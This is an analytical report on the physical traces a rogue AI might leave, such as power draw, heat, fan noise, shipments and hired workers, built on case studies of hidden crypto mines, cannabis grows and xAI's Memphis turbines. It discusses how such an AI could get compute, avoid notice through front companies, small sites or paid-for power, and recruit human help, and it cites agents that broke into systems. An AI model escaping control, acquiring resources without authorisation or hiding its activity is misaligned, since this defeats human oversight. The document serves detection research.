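# Physical traces of rogue AI activity that local people could notice

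## What a rogue AI would need from the physical world, and who could see it

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues an activity no responsible person has authorised and that its developer or operator does not control. It runs on chips, which draw current, give off heat, take up space in a building and have to be delivered there. Its physical traces are effects that someone can perceive or measure offline, such as fan noise through a party wall, an electricity bill out of proportion to the premises, or a job offer from an employer nobody has met. Local observers are the people who come across these traces in ordinary life or work, including neighbours, landlords, meter technicians, suppliers, drivers, inspectors and hired workers.

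Policy writers more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments, applies it to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An AI can be rogue before that point, for example if it rents a server with money nobody gave it, even if its developer could shut it down within an hour of finding out. Samuel Hammond, whose view appears in *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses "rogue" more narrowly, for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. A rogue AI need not be malicious. When an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, headlines described it as rogue, but Alan Woodward, an expert quoted by Scientific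 American, denied that it had really run amok. The choice of label doesn't affect what neighbours might notice, such as the noise of cooling fans.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little outside validation. If a system behaves differently under test, or the monitoring has a gap, those safeguards may all miss it. A local observer such as a meter technician would provide independent detection, because their checks would not fail for the same reasons.

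Proposals for outside monitoring have mostly concerned digital evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve observable traces of an AI outside human control, including chat transcripts that users publish and network traffic to the companies that host large models. A neighbour or a driver would not come across any of the twelve. The paper also found that outsiders can see less as an AI agent moves from cloud servers to machines run locally. But running machines locally produces heat, deliveries and an electricity bill, so the physical evidence may grow as the digital evidence shrinks.

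### Three ways to get computing capacity

According to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an AI system would have to do three things to keep itself going. It would have to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, spend it on more computing power, and install itself on new machines. It could get the computing power from its own site, rented servers or hijacked computers, and who might notice depends largely on which it uses.

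A rogue AI setting up its own site would have every physical need at once. Someone would have to buy the chips, lease a building, arrange a power supply, receive the crates and wire everything up. Landlords and utilities don't sign contracts with software, so the AI would presumably need a front company, a business whose stated purpose hides who is buying, renting or hiring, and why. It would also need a cover story, an innocent explanation for the activity that people can see.

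Renting servers removes nearly all of these needs, because the cloud company already owns the chips and the building, pays for the electricity and has explained the noise to its neighbours. The AI still needs an account, a way to pay and an identity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven of them on the individual skills needed for self-replication. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, setting up machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a "Know Your Customer" check, which financial firms use to verify a client's identity. The institute inferred that such models would face significant barriers without human enablers. Newer models have overtaken those seven, so the result is better evidence that identity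 checks are an obstacle than that a current system would fail them. If a person helps by lending a face or a bank account, their involvement is a trace that others could notice.

Hijacked compute is capacity taken from devices or servers without their owners' consent. It requires no purchase, lease or identity check, and the owners pay for the electricity. They also bear the physical effects, such as a hot machine or a rising bill, which may be very small and spread across a great many addresses. This route also has the closest real precedents, since in 2026 agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

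How much computing capacity a rogue AI would need depends on what it is doing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, total about one terabyte for the largest open models, which fits on a portable drive. An AI that only had to keep running could therefore get by with very little hardware, while training a successor or running thousands of copies at once would take far more.

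### Six needs and the people who would meet them first

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) identifies what responders could cut off by listing what an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. He considers all five necessary for operating on a global scale, though some of them would be enough for survival in one place. Local observers need a slightly different list, because they would notice a crate or a job advert before they noticed the infrastructure behind it. That list has six entries: computing, electricity, hardware, buildings, shipping and human labour.

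For computing, the first witnesses would be system administrators, data-centre technicians, repair shops and the owners of hijacked devices. Large installations need many people to maintain them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines secret training runs on the scale of 100,000 leading AI chips and finds that the main obstacle to hiding one under the sea is the amount of hands-on maintenance. Maintenance is easy on land, but technicians still have to come and go.

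The first people to notice a site's electricity use would be the utility's billing staff and meter technicians, or a landlord who pays the bill. The pattern of use can matter as much as the amount. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a computing site draws a high, flat load day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. Nearly all of that energy leaves the chips as heat, and the cooling equipment makes noise that neighbours can hear. An operator with its own generators could avoid drawing power from the utility, but most generators need fuel, and the fuel supplier would know the address.

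Hardware passes through sales staff, distributors and installers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private paperwork could help reveal a hidden site. For example, a cooling supplier who never sees a chip may still notice that an order for a furniture warehouse is far larger than such a building could use.

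Estate agents, landlords, electricians, fire and building inspectors, and people who work next door might notice something at the building. Freight forwarders, customs officers, drivers and warehouse hands see the declared contents, weight and address of shipments, and can sometimes tell that these don't match. Neither the building nor the shipping is certain to leave a strong trace. According to the underwater study, an ordinary industrial building is an easier hiding place than the seabed or a disused mine, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and nobody remarks on staff going in and out.

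A rogue AI's other physical needs all depend on human labour. Until robots can do the work cheaply and reliably, somebody has to unload the lorry, replace the failed part and turn up when an official wants to meet the manager. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists "unauthorized resource acquisition", which includes recruiting human assistance, as one of seven indicators that an AI may be slipping out of control. Hired workers are probably the best placed of all local observers, because they have been inside the building, while a neighbour only hears its fans. They have also received instructions and wages, and may have noticed that their employer never appears in person.

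### From chips to power

The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each needs about one kilowatt of electrical power, including servers and cooling. The ordinary loads in the table come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size of site | Continuous draw | Ordinary customers with a comparable steady load |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | about 100 kW | a mid-size business with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations |
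| 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1 MW | a large hospital or hotel, a cold-storage warehouse, a supermarket with extensive refrigeration |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | a paper mill, a chemical plant, a large hospital or university campus |

The smallest of these sites fits inside a 12-metre container, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with comparable electricity use. Even a 10 MW site is not unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each. They nonetheless estimate that a site becomes recognisable from outside at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody is trying to hide it.

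The conversion of 1 kW per H100 is rough and will become outdated as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses Nvidia's data sheet to estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, so the round figure is on the low side. Newer chips, however, need less power for the same computation. Performance per watt has been rising by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or 2.56 over two years. After two years at that rate, a site using new chips with the capacity of 1,000 H100s would draw around 390 kW instead of 1 MW, which is closer to the demand of a big shop than that of a hospital.

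Converted to power, Barnett's figures come to 10 to 100 MW for training a frontier model, which is an industrial load, and a few kilowatts for running one copy of it. Many homes can draw a few kilowatts, so it seems unlikely that anyone at the utility would find that unusual.

### From trace to action

A trace does nothing by itself. Before it can work as a check on a rogue AI, four things have to happen:

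1. The trace exists.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone interprets it correctly.
4. Someone with the power to act does so.

A potential trace leads to action only if it gets through all four steps. If it had an even chance at each, it would lead to action one time in sixteen. Several traces and several observers improve those odds, unless the observers all fail at the same step.

Whether a rogue AI leaves a physical trace depends mostly on the size of its operation and how it gets its computing capacity. People nearby are more likely to notice a trace if they know what is normal for the place. A landlord with forty units, for example, has a basis for comparison that a first-time tenant next door lacks.

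Interpretation is likely to be the hardest step. The base rate, meaning the share of all sites, orders or job offers that really involve a rogue AI, must be tiny and may so far be zero. Almost every steady 1 MW load is a cold store, a hospital or another ordinary site. But an observer doesn't have to identify a rogue AI to stop its activity. An inspector who concludes that the people in unit 14 are stealing electricity, and has the supply cut, stops the activity no matter who or what is behind it. Governments would need to know more. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and proper attribution of the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

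Not everyone who notices something can act on it. A customs officer can hold a crate and a utility can disconnect a customer, but a neighbour can only complain to someone else. At higher levels, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The steps go fastest when one person can take the last three alone. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how the maintainer of an open-source project spotted an AI agent's attempt to slip in malicious code and refused to approve it.

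### Two expectations, and the evidence for them

Some people who think about this problem tend to expect growth to expose a rogue AI, because more capability takes more chips, which need more power, floor space, deliveries and staff, until somebody asks questions. Others tend to expect that a capable AI can avoid notice by staying small or by looking like any other business on the industrial estate.

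Nobody has been able to test either expectation directly, because no large covert project run by an AI is publicly known. Bollinger and colleagues say they could not validate their detection frameworks against real incidents, since none has been confirmed. The evidence is therefore largely by analogy. Some comes from AI agents that have employed people or used other people's machines, and the rest from human operations that hid similar things, such as cryptocurrency mines, smuggled chips and secret laboratories. These comparisons can mislead in either direction. Human conspirators get greedy, quarrel and inform on one another, which an AI might not do, but they can also do their own physical work. The known cases are also all hidden operations that somebody eventually found, which probably makes discovery look easier than it is.

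## Hidden cryptocurrency mines in Malaysia: electricity, heat and noise

Illegal cryptocurrency mines are the closest large precedent for a rogue AI running its own hardware. Bitcoin miners use specialised computers that make trillions of calculations a second for a chance to validate transactions and earn new coins. The machines earn nothing while switched off, so their owners leave them on day and night. Like AI chips, the machines run hot and need fans. Malaysia has an unusually full record of hidden mines, because thousands of miners there have stolen electricity and the main utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), has spent years looking for them. Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator obtains power properly and pays taxes.

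These sites need very few people. In July 2026 police in the southern state of Johor raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running around the clock for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) reports that the premises were three houses and a shop-house, and that one manager ran all four while two outside technicians looked after the wiring and the machines. Police believe the men earned around RM5,000 a month (about $1,200), and were still looking for other members of the group and for whoever was behind the rental arrangements. An AI with money would be in roughly the same position as the owners, who had kept away and left the physical work to three hired men.

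Many sites have nobody in them. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the deputy home minister told parliament of 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, which led to 75,578 seized machines and 629 arrests. That is about 25 machines a raid, and so few arrests that at least three raids in four ended without one.

The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) reports that TNB found illegal electricity use at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion. In May 2026 a deputy energy minister estimated the loss at RM700 million a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). The earlier total averages about RM800 million a year, so the newer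 estimate doesn't suggest that losses are growing.

Case counts suggest the opposite, but they are hard to interpret. The state of Melaka recorded 85 cases in 2025, up from 30 in 2024, and Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026) quotes a state official who took this to mean that mining was spreading. Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026) reports that the national energy minister attributed the rise in electricity theft cases generally to better detection. The older figures also conflict. The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms* (2025) gives TNB's count as 610 cases in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. But Sinnappan (2021), in *5,278 crypto-related electricity theft cases detected from 2018*, reported TNB's count as 1,160 for 2018 and 610 for the first half of 2021. If the earlier report is right, cases roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024 instead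 of nearly quadrupling.

### How much power the mines took

TNB's loss can be turned into a rough amount of computing. Suppose that each stolen kilowatt-hour (kWh) cost the utility RM0.50:

- RM4.57 billion ÷ RM0.50 per kWh = about 9.1 billion kWh, or 9.1 TWh
- January 2020 to August 2025 = about 49,700 hours
- 9.1 billion kWh ÷ 49,700 hours = about 184,000 kW, or 184 MW

That much electricity would power roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each, which is more than Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips for training a frontier model.

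The price of RM0.50 per kWh is an assumption, but we can check it against the Johor raid. TNB put its loss there at RM67,502 for about a month. At the assumed price, that is 135,000 kWh, or 2.6 kW for each of the 71 machines. Common Bitcoin machines draw about 1.5 to 3.5 kW, so the price is plausible. A price of RM0.40 would also fit and would raise the national figure to about 230 MW, while RM0.60 would lower it to about 150 MW.

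The Johor premises drew about 47 kW each. If that was typical, around 4,000 sites were running at any one time.

The calculation also assumes that mining caused all of the loss, whereas the minister attributed it "largely" to mining. But Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert quoted in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), thinks the total is probably a lower bound, because it covers only premises that officials found and inspected.

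A rogue AI with enough power for 180,000 AI chips would still have to obtain the chips. Bitcoin machines do a single kind of calculation and can't run an AI model. Anyone can buy them, while the most advanced AI chips are expensive and subject to export controls. Thousands of houses on ordinary internet connections would also be a poor place to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The houses would be better suited to an AI running many separate copies of itself, each on a few chips.

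### From a gap in the accounts to a front door

TNB starts its search by comparing the power going into an area with the power recorded by customers' meters. Electricity reaches a group of customers through a local substation, where a transformer lowers the voltage, and TNB has been fitting meters to some of these transformers to measure the power going in. The two amounts never match exactly, because cables lose a little energy as heat. A larger gap means that somebody in the area is using power nobody is paying for, but it doesn't show which building the power is going to.

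The same comparison works for a single house. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 California case in which police asked a utility to put an extra meter on the pole outside a home. The meter showed far more electricity reaching the house than the customer was billed for. The police used this to help obtain a warrant, and found cannabis plants growing under lights.

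Smart meters send each customer's readings to TNB by radio, which makes tampering and odd patterns of use easier to spot. By 2025 there were 5.56 million of them in Peninsular Malaysia. A smart meter can't record power that bypasses it, so when a miner has tapped the cable, smart meters probably help mainly by giving TNB a more accurate total of metered use to subtract from the power supplied to the area. TNB also keeps a database of owners and tenants it suspects of stealing power for mining, and uses it to choose which premises to inspect.

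Officials narrow their search from a street to a building by checking for heat and electricity use. According to *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, drones fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses to find unexpected heat, while police on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. A thermal camera is most useful where the building should be cold. An empty house that gives off 47 kW of heat, as much as more than twenty electric fan heaters on full, stands out, but a bakery or a laundry might not.

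Miners have tried to hide most of these traces. The Bloomberg report mentions heat shields, security cameras and frequent moves between empty shops and deserted houses. In Cryptonewz's *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years*, the head of the Malaysian police's criminal investigation department says that the groups prefer premises with few passers-by, install soundproofing and heavy ventilation, and move every few months.

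The electricity theft itself left some of the traces. At an unoccupied house in Melaka, somebody had covered the cables with curtain fabric, but the illegal connection was disrupting the electricity supply to three nearby homes. In February 2025, Malaysian police found another mine because the house had exploded. Investigators concluded that the illegal wiring had short-circuited. The Canadian utility BC Hydro also warns that lines carrying more power than it expects can fail or catch fire.

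People can notice noise without any equipment. In June 2022, police followed up complaints about a loud house in Sepang, south of Kuala Lumpur, and found 36 mining machines and nine blower fans in the living room and bedrooms (The Vibes, *Loud noises expose bitcoin mining activity*, 2022). Other miners played recordings of nature to cover the sound of their machines, but residents reported strange bird noises to the authorities, and officers found the machines.

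The birdsong recordings probably failed to mask the fans because they had to be about as loud and play for as long. A steady hum could come from an air conditioner, and many people would put up with it, but loud birdsong from a closed building at all hours is much harder to explain. The Bloomberg report doesn't say how often this happened, so the episode is evidence that masking can backfire, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

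### How long the sites ran, and how many began with a tip

Malaysian officials don't appear to have published an average time to discovery, and it varies widely between cases. The Johor sites lasted about a month. Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000* ("House becomes Bitcoin mine, owner at a loss over RM100,000 claim") describes two landlords who suspected nothing until TNB wrote to them. One, near Kuantan, had let his house about six months earlier, and the other had let hers for two years. The first had met his tenant once, after which the rent arrived on time through a cash deposit machine.

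The loss figures give a rough estimate of how long the average mine ran before it was raided. The operation raided in July 2026 cost TNB about RM950 per machine per month. Between January 2025 and June 2026, Johor police raided 16 other premises with 158 machines and losses of nearly RM1 million. At the same rate per machine, those sites would have run for six or seven months on average. Nationally, the average raid found 25 machines and the average loss was about RM330,000 per premises, which gives around fourteen months at that rate.

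I would not put much weight on the national figure alone, because TNB's count of premises and the home ministry's count of raids don't cover the same cases.

TNB's loss figures are also estimates, and they can change a lot. TNB first claimed more than RM500,000 from the Kuantan landlord, then reduced this to RM100,000 after a meeting. Spread over six months, the lower sum is about RM17,000 a month, almost exactly what each of the Johor premises cost. If other claims in the national total were as inflated as the first Kuantan claim, both the fourteen months and the 184 MW are too high.

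Smart meters may be helping TNB catch thieves sooner. Between 2021 and 2025 it detected 5,133 cases of theft among customers with smart meters, with losses of RM41 million, or about RM8,000 a case. The low average could mean that TNB caught these thieves early, or that most of them were households stealing small amounts. In a statement titled *Government should ensure TNB acts within hours to combat electricity theft*, the political party DAP Malaysia cites a landlord with a bill of RM1.1 million and argues that real-time data should let TNB respond within hours.

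The best evidence on tips comes from TNB's statement to The Star. TNB counted an average of 2,303 mining-related theft cases a year from 2020 to 2024. It also reported 1,699 complaints over the same period, "with an average of 340 per month", but 340 is almost certainly the yearly average, since 1,699 divided by five is about 340. If so, complaints could have started at most 15% of cases, even if each one led to a different mine. The count may leave out tips that went straight to the police, but the utility and its partners still seem to have found most sites without a neighbour's help.

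### What would still be visible if the bills were paid

Much of this detection depends on electricity theft, and a rogue AI would have less reason to steal power than a Bitcoin miner. Police estimated the Johor group's profit at RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month. Paying for its electricity would have cost about RM67,500 a month, or between two-thirds and five-sixths of that profit. Azzuhri told DW that since April 2024, when the reward for mining Bitcoin halved, mining "only makes sense if your power is extremely cheap or stolen". At the same assumed price, an H100 would use about RM360 of electricity a month, which is under $100 for a chip that sold for tens of thousands of dollars when new. An AI that could afford the chips could presumably afford the electricity, and paying for it would remove several of the traces that exposed the miners.

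| Trace | If the operator pays for the power |
|---|---|
| Gap between power supplied and power billed | Disappears |
| Tampered meter or illegal cable | Disappears |
| Neighbours' supply failing, or a fire from illegal wiring | Much less likely with a proper connection |
| High, steady consumption | Remains, and now appears in the customer's own records |
| Heat from the building | Remains |
| Fan noise | Remains |

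High electricity consumption is suspicious only when it is unusual for the type of building. A house drawing 47 kW would stand out, but a commercial unit drawing that much on a properly registered account would look like many other small businesses. North American cities have searched for cannabis farms by looking for homes with unusually high consumption.

Sacramento's police went furthest, asking the city's electricity utility about every three months for a list of homes that had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month, an average of 3.8 kW. They also asked the utility to identify homes whose consumption followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, because growers run their lamps on those schedules. According to the city's court filing, nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal cannabis growing began with the utility's data, so electricity use alone can lead investigators to a small site.

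Growers responded by using more efficient equipment, and the police lowered the threshold to keep up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. By then it was flagging large houses and homes with air conditioning or heat pumps. The magazine Reason reports that searches often turned up fish tanks, medical equipment and people mining cryptocurrency. Finding miners is a little surprising, because a machine that runs day and night shouldn't match the 12-hour or 18-hour cycle of grow lamps. A home with four H100s would have crossed the consumption threshold, but a filter designed for lamps should not have flagged it.

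Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) has since restricted the programme, ordering the utility to stop giving police customer lists by zip code unless there was an ongoing investigation. EFF reports that the court had ruled that routine requests covering whole areas, without evidence of a particular crime, did not count as ongoing investigations. A Californian utility could still detect a flat, heavy load in a house, but it could not give a list of such houses to police just because an AI might be in one of them.

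In British Columbia, fire inspectors did the follow-up. City of Surrey (2007) describes a list of nearly 1,000 addresses where BC Hydro had recorded unusually high consumption in the latest billing period, so these homes were drawing power through the meter. Electricity Forum's *Innocent ratepayers caught in grow-op war* reports that ten municipalities carried out 3,528 inspections between 2005 and 2009 and found safety violations associated with cannabis growing in 2,311 homes, or about two-thirds. That is a high success rate, but cannabis farms were common there and hidden AI sites presumably are not. Growers adapted here as well. According to Surrey Now-Leader's *Stamping out marijuana grows*, the number of farms found in Surrey fell from 445 to 82 a year, but the city's fire chief did not think the problem had gone away.

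Noise from a mine can reach neighbours even if the operator pays for its electricity or generates its own. *US rural communities bearing the brunt of bitcoin mining* (Cabico, 2025) reports that people in a New York village call the noise and pollution from a mine that generates its own power "relentless". Science Friday heard similar complaints from Granbury, Texas, where a company runs a mine openly. Both mines are far larger than a rented house, so they don't show how small a site could be and still bother neighbours.

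Heat helped reveal a cryptocurrency mine in Sandwell, England, which West Midlands Police raided in May 2021. According to The Independent's *Police looking for cannabis farm find illegal crypto ‘mine’ instead*, police suspected that the unit, on an industrial estate, was a cannabis farm because people visited at different times of day, it had a lot of visible wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone detected a strong heat source from above. Inside, they found about 100 computers.

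None of those signs depended on stolen electricity. Police learned that the supply had been bypassed only when they asked the network company, so a mine whose operator paid for electricity could have looked the same from outside and led to the same raid. A sergeant on the case said that, as she understood it, mining was not itself illegal, but taking the electricity for it clearly was. The theft gave the police a reason to seize the machines, and if the operator had been paying, the police would have had no obvious offence to investigate.

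## Computing sites large and small: xAI in Memphis and the search for unlisted data centres

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never hid its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The city's Chamber of Commerce announced it in June 2024 as the future "world's largest supercomputer". Cardoso Llach (2025), in *The Mississippi Colossus*, describes how the company took over a former Electrolux appliance factory near Boxtown, a neighbourhood that freed slaves founded in 1863. But nobody told residents how many gas turbines would power the site. They and their lawyers worked that out from outside the fence, and later from an aircraft.

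### Counting the turbines

Residents reported rows of turbines at the site within about six weeks of the announcement, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which has since sued the company. In July 2024 the center asked the county health department for the site's permits. A county attorney replied on 1 August that there were no applications to build or operate anything at that address.

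The group then wrote to the department. Its letter, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), is a good record of how much outsiders can learn without going in. The make and model of the four largest turbines were visible from the property line, and the manufacturer's data sheet gave their output as 16 MW each. Commercial satellite images showed 14 smaller ones. The lawyers couldn't identify those, so they used a press report of 2.5 MW each, which itself seems to have come from someone on X looking at satellite pictures. Together that makes:

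- 4 × 16 MW + 14 × 2.5 MW = 99 MW

That is enough for about 100,000 H100-equivalents, Barnett's upper figure for a frontier training run.

Aerial photographs that the group released in April 2025 showed more turbines, 35 in all, and the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't show which turbines were running, so the group arranged another flight with a thermal camera. The new images, dated 24 April, showed more than 30 turbines in operation. A single thermal image might overcount slightly because a turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but that would hardly explain such a large difference.

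The county had not yet permitted any of them. xAI had applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines, and the health department issued the permit on 2 July, as the Tri-State Defender also reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* dates permits for 15 temporary turbines to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the county's reply and the date of xAI's application. It also credits aerial photography with discovering the unpermitted turbines, although residents had reported them and the lawyers had written to the county months before the flights.

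Officials had said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. A lawyer for the group, quoted by Fortune (2025), replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days were over anyway. In June 2025 the group formally notified xAI that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI then removed the turbines that its permit application didn't cover, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 still there.

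Residents noticed the turbines within a few weeks but took nearly a year to get the extra ones removed. Most of the delay was in getting officials to act, because those who could have done so had accepted that the turbines were legal.

Sound and smell were less informative. The engines droned day and night, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of “The Peace of Plenty”* (2026), but listeners can't tell from the noise how many engines are running. A Boxtown resident who lives a mile from the site told MLK50 (2025) that one morning the air smelled more chemical than the usual rotten cabbage, and that she thought the supercomputer could be the cause. She may have been right, but the area also has a large steel plant, and a smell is hard to trace to one of several factories.

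### A power plant that neighbours heard first

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line. It now supplies a second data centre. According to the law center's timeline, the first public sign of turbines running there came in November, when neighbours began to complain about noise. The NAACP later said in a lawsuit that xAI had installed turbines from August onwards, so the first of them may have run for up to three months before anyone complained publicly.

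The company has tried to screen the site. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney describes black privacy fabric along the fence, with metal stacks rising above it and exhaust shimmering in the heat. She also found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle the noise.

CBS News measured 50 to 60 decibels near the site at night, according to NDTV's *Noise From Plant Powering Musk's AI Data Centres Keeps Mississippi Locals Awake*. The World Health Organization recommends 40. Sound energy increases tenfold with every 10 decibels, so residents were getting 10 to 100 times the recommended amount. One resident, interviewed in WKMS's *Noise pollution from data centers is coming* (2026), runs box fans indoors to drown out the turbines but still feels what he calls "pressure".

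Again, the neighbours knew that something was running but not how much. In April 2026 the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in its lawsuit. By July state regulators had counted 69, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Journalists also repeated the Memphis method with a thermal drone for Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in 2025 that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers, which made them "temporary" and "mobile". It later let some run for five months beyond the usual 12, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 30 October 2026 a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources and let the NAACP's case proceed. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to shut them down while the case continued,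 according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

An exemption like this also removes a paper record, because a company that doesn't need a permit files no application for a clerk to read or a lawyer to request. People outside the site then have to count the machines themselves.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that hiding electricity use from a utility is fairly easy at any scale, because an operator can generate its own power. xAI generated its own power at both sites, and people saw and heard the generators. At this size, going off the grid keeps electricity use out of the utility's records but creates noise and exhaust that reach whole neighbourhoods. A much smaller site would be harder to notice. One towable generator can supply 100 kW, a twenty-fifth of the output of one of the smaller Memphis turbines.

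### What is visible from above at each size

The people who photographed xAI's site in Memphis already knew where it was. Searchers looking for an unannounced data centre need a feature that distinguishes it from other buildings, which is usually its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what cooling equipment data centres of three sizes would have, and how many ordinary American buildings have something similar.

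| Size of site | Cooling equipment | Comparable equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled plant | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square metres have any cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad | 3% of buildings have central chillers, with 19% of all floor space |
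| 100 H100-equivalents | a few outdoor units like those of an ordinary air-conditioning system | 43% of buildings have packaged air conditioning, with 58% of all floor space |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has so much cooling equipment for the size of its building. A hall for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers would be much more surprising beside a building that small than beside a very large factory.

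At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment and electricity load resemble those of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller plant on a small or mid-size commercial building unremarkable, but their own figures make this a little doubtful. If the 3% of buildings with chillers account for 19% of the floor space, they are about six times the average size, so a chiller on a small building may still look odd to somebody who knows cooling equipment. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits in a 12-metre container, and they find nothing distinctive on the outside.

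The main test of these limits is a program by Joshua Clymer designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They don't say how many larger sites there were, and only four were small. A program that could find one small site in three would still miss four in a row about 20% of the time. The result is decent evidence that small sites are harder to find, but it doesn't establish that the difficulty starts at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten list their reliance on this single analysis as a limitation, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

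Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside of the building.

### How researchers find data centres that nobody lists

There is no complete public list of data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, has made the most ambitious open attempt to map the big ones, using satellite images, permits and company documents. Its researchers first look for a site in published images. If that fails, they use AI tools to search text, and often find a more precise address in a document such as a permit application. They then check satellite images taken over months or years to see when the builders cleared the land, put on the roof and finished.

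The researchers next estimate the site's power. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter. A model uses these details to estimate cooling capacity, which indicates how much electricity the site can use. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. For the first Memphis site, the method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure was 300 MW.

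Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. The institute had traced a much larger share of chips, 15.7 million out of 20.2 million, to the companies that own them. Finding a chip's owner is evidently much easier than finding the building it is in, and some chips have no known owner. Epoch AI expects to miss some sites because no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It also warns that many data centres below 100 MW (a thousand times the size of the container) could add up to significant computing capacity.

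The Federation of American Scientists' study similarly concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known address but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. One of its examples is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project, already shows some white storage units and two fenced construction yards, but nothing that would have identified the site as a future data centre.

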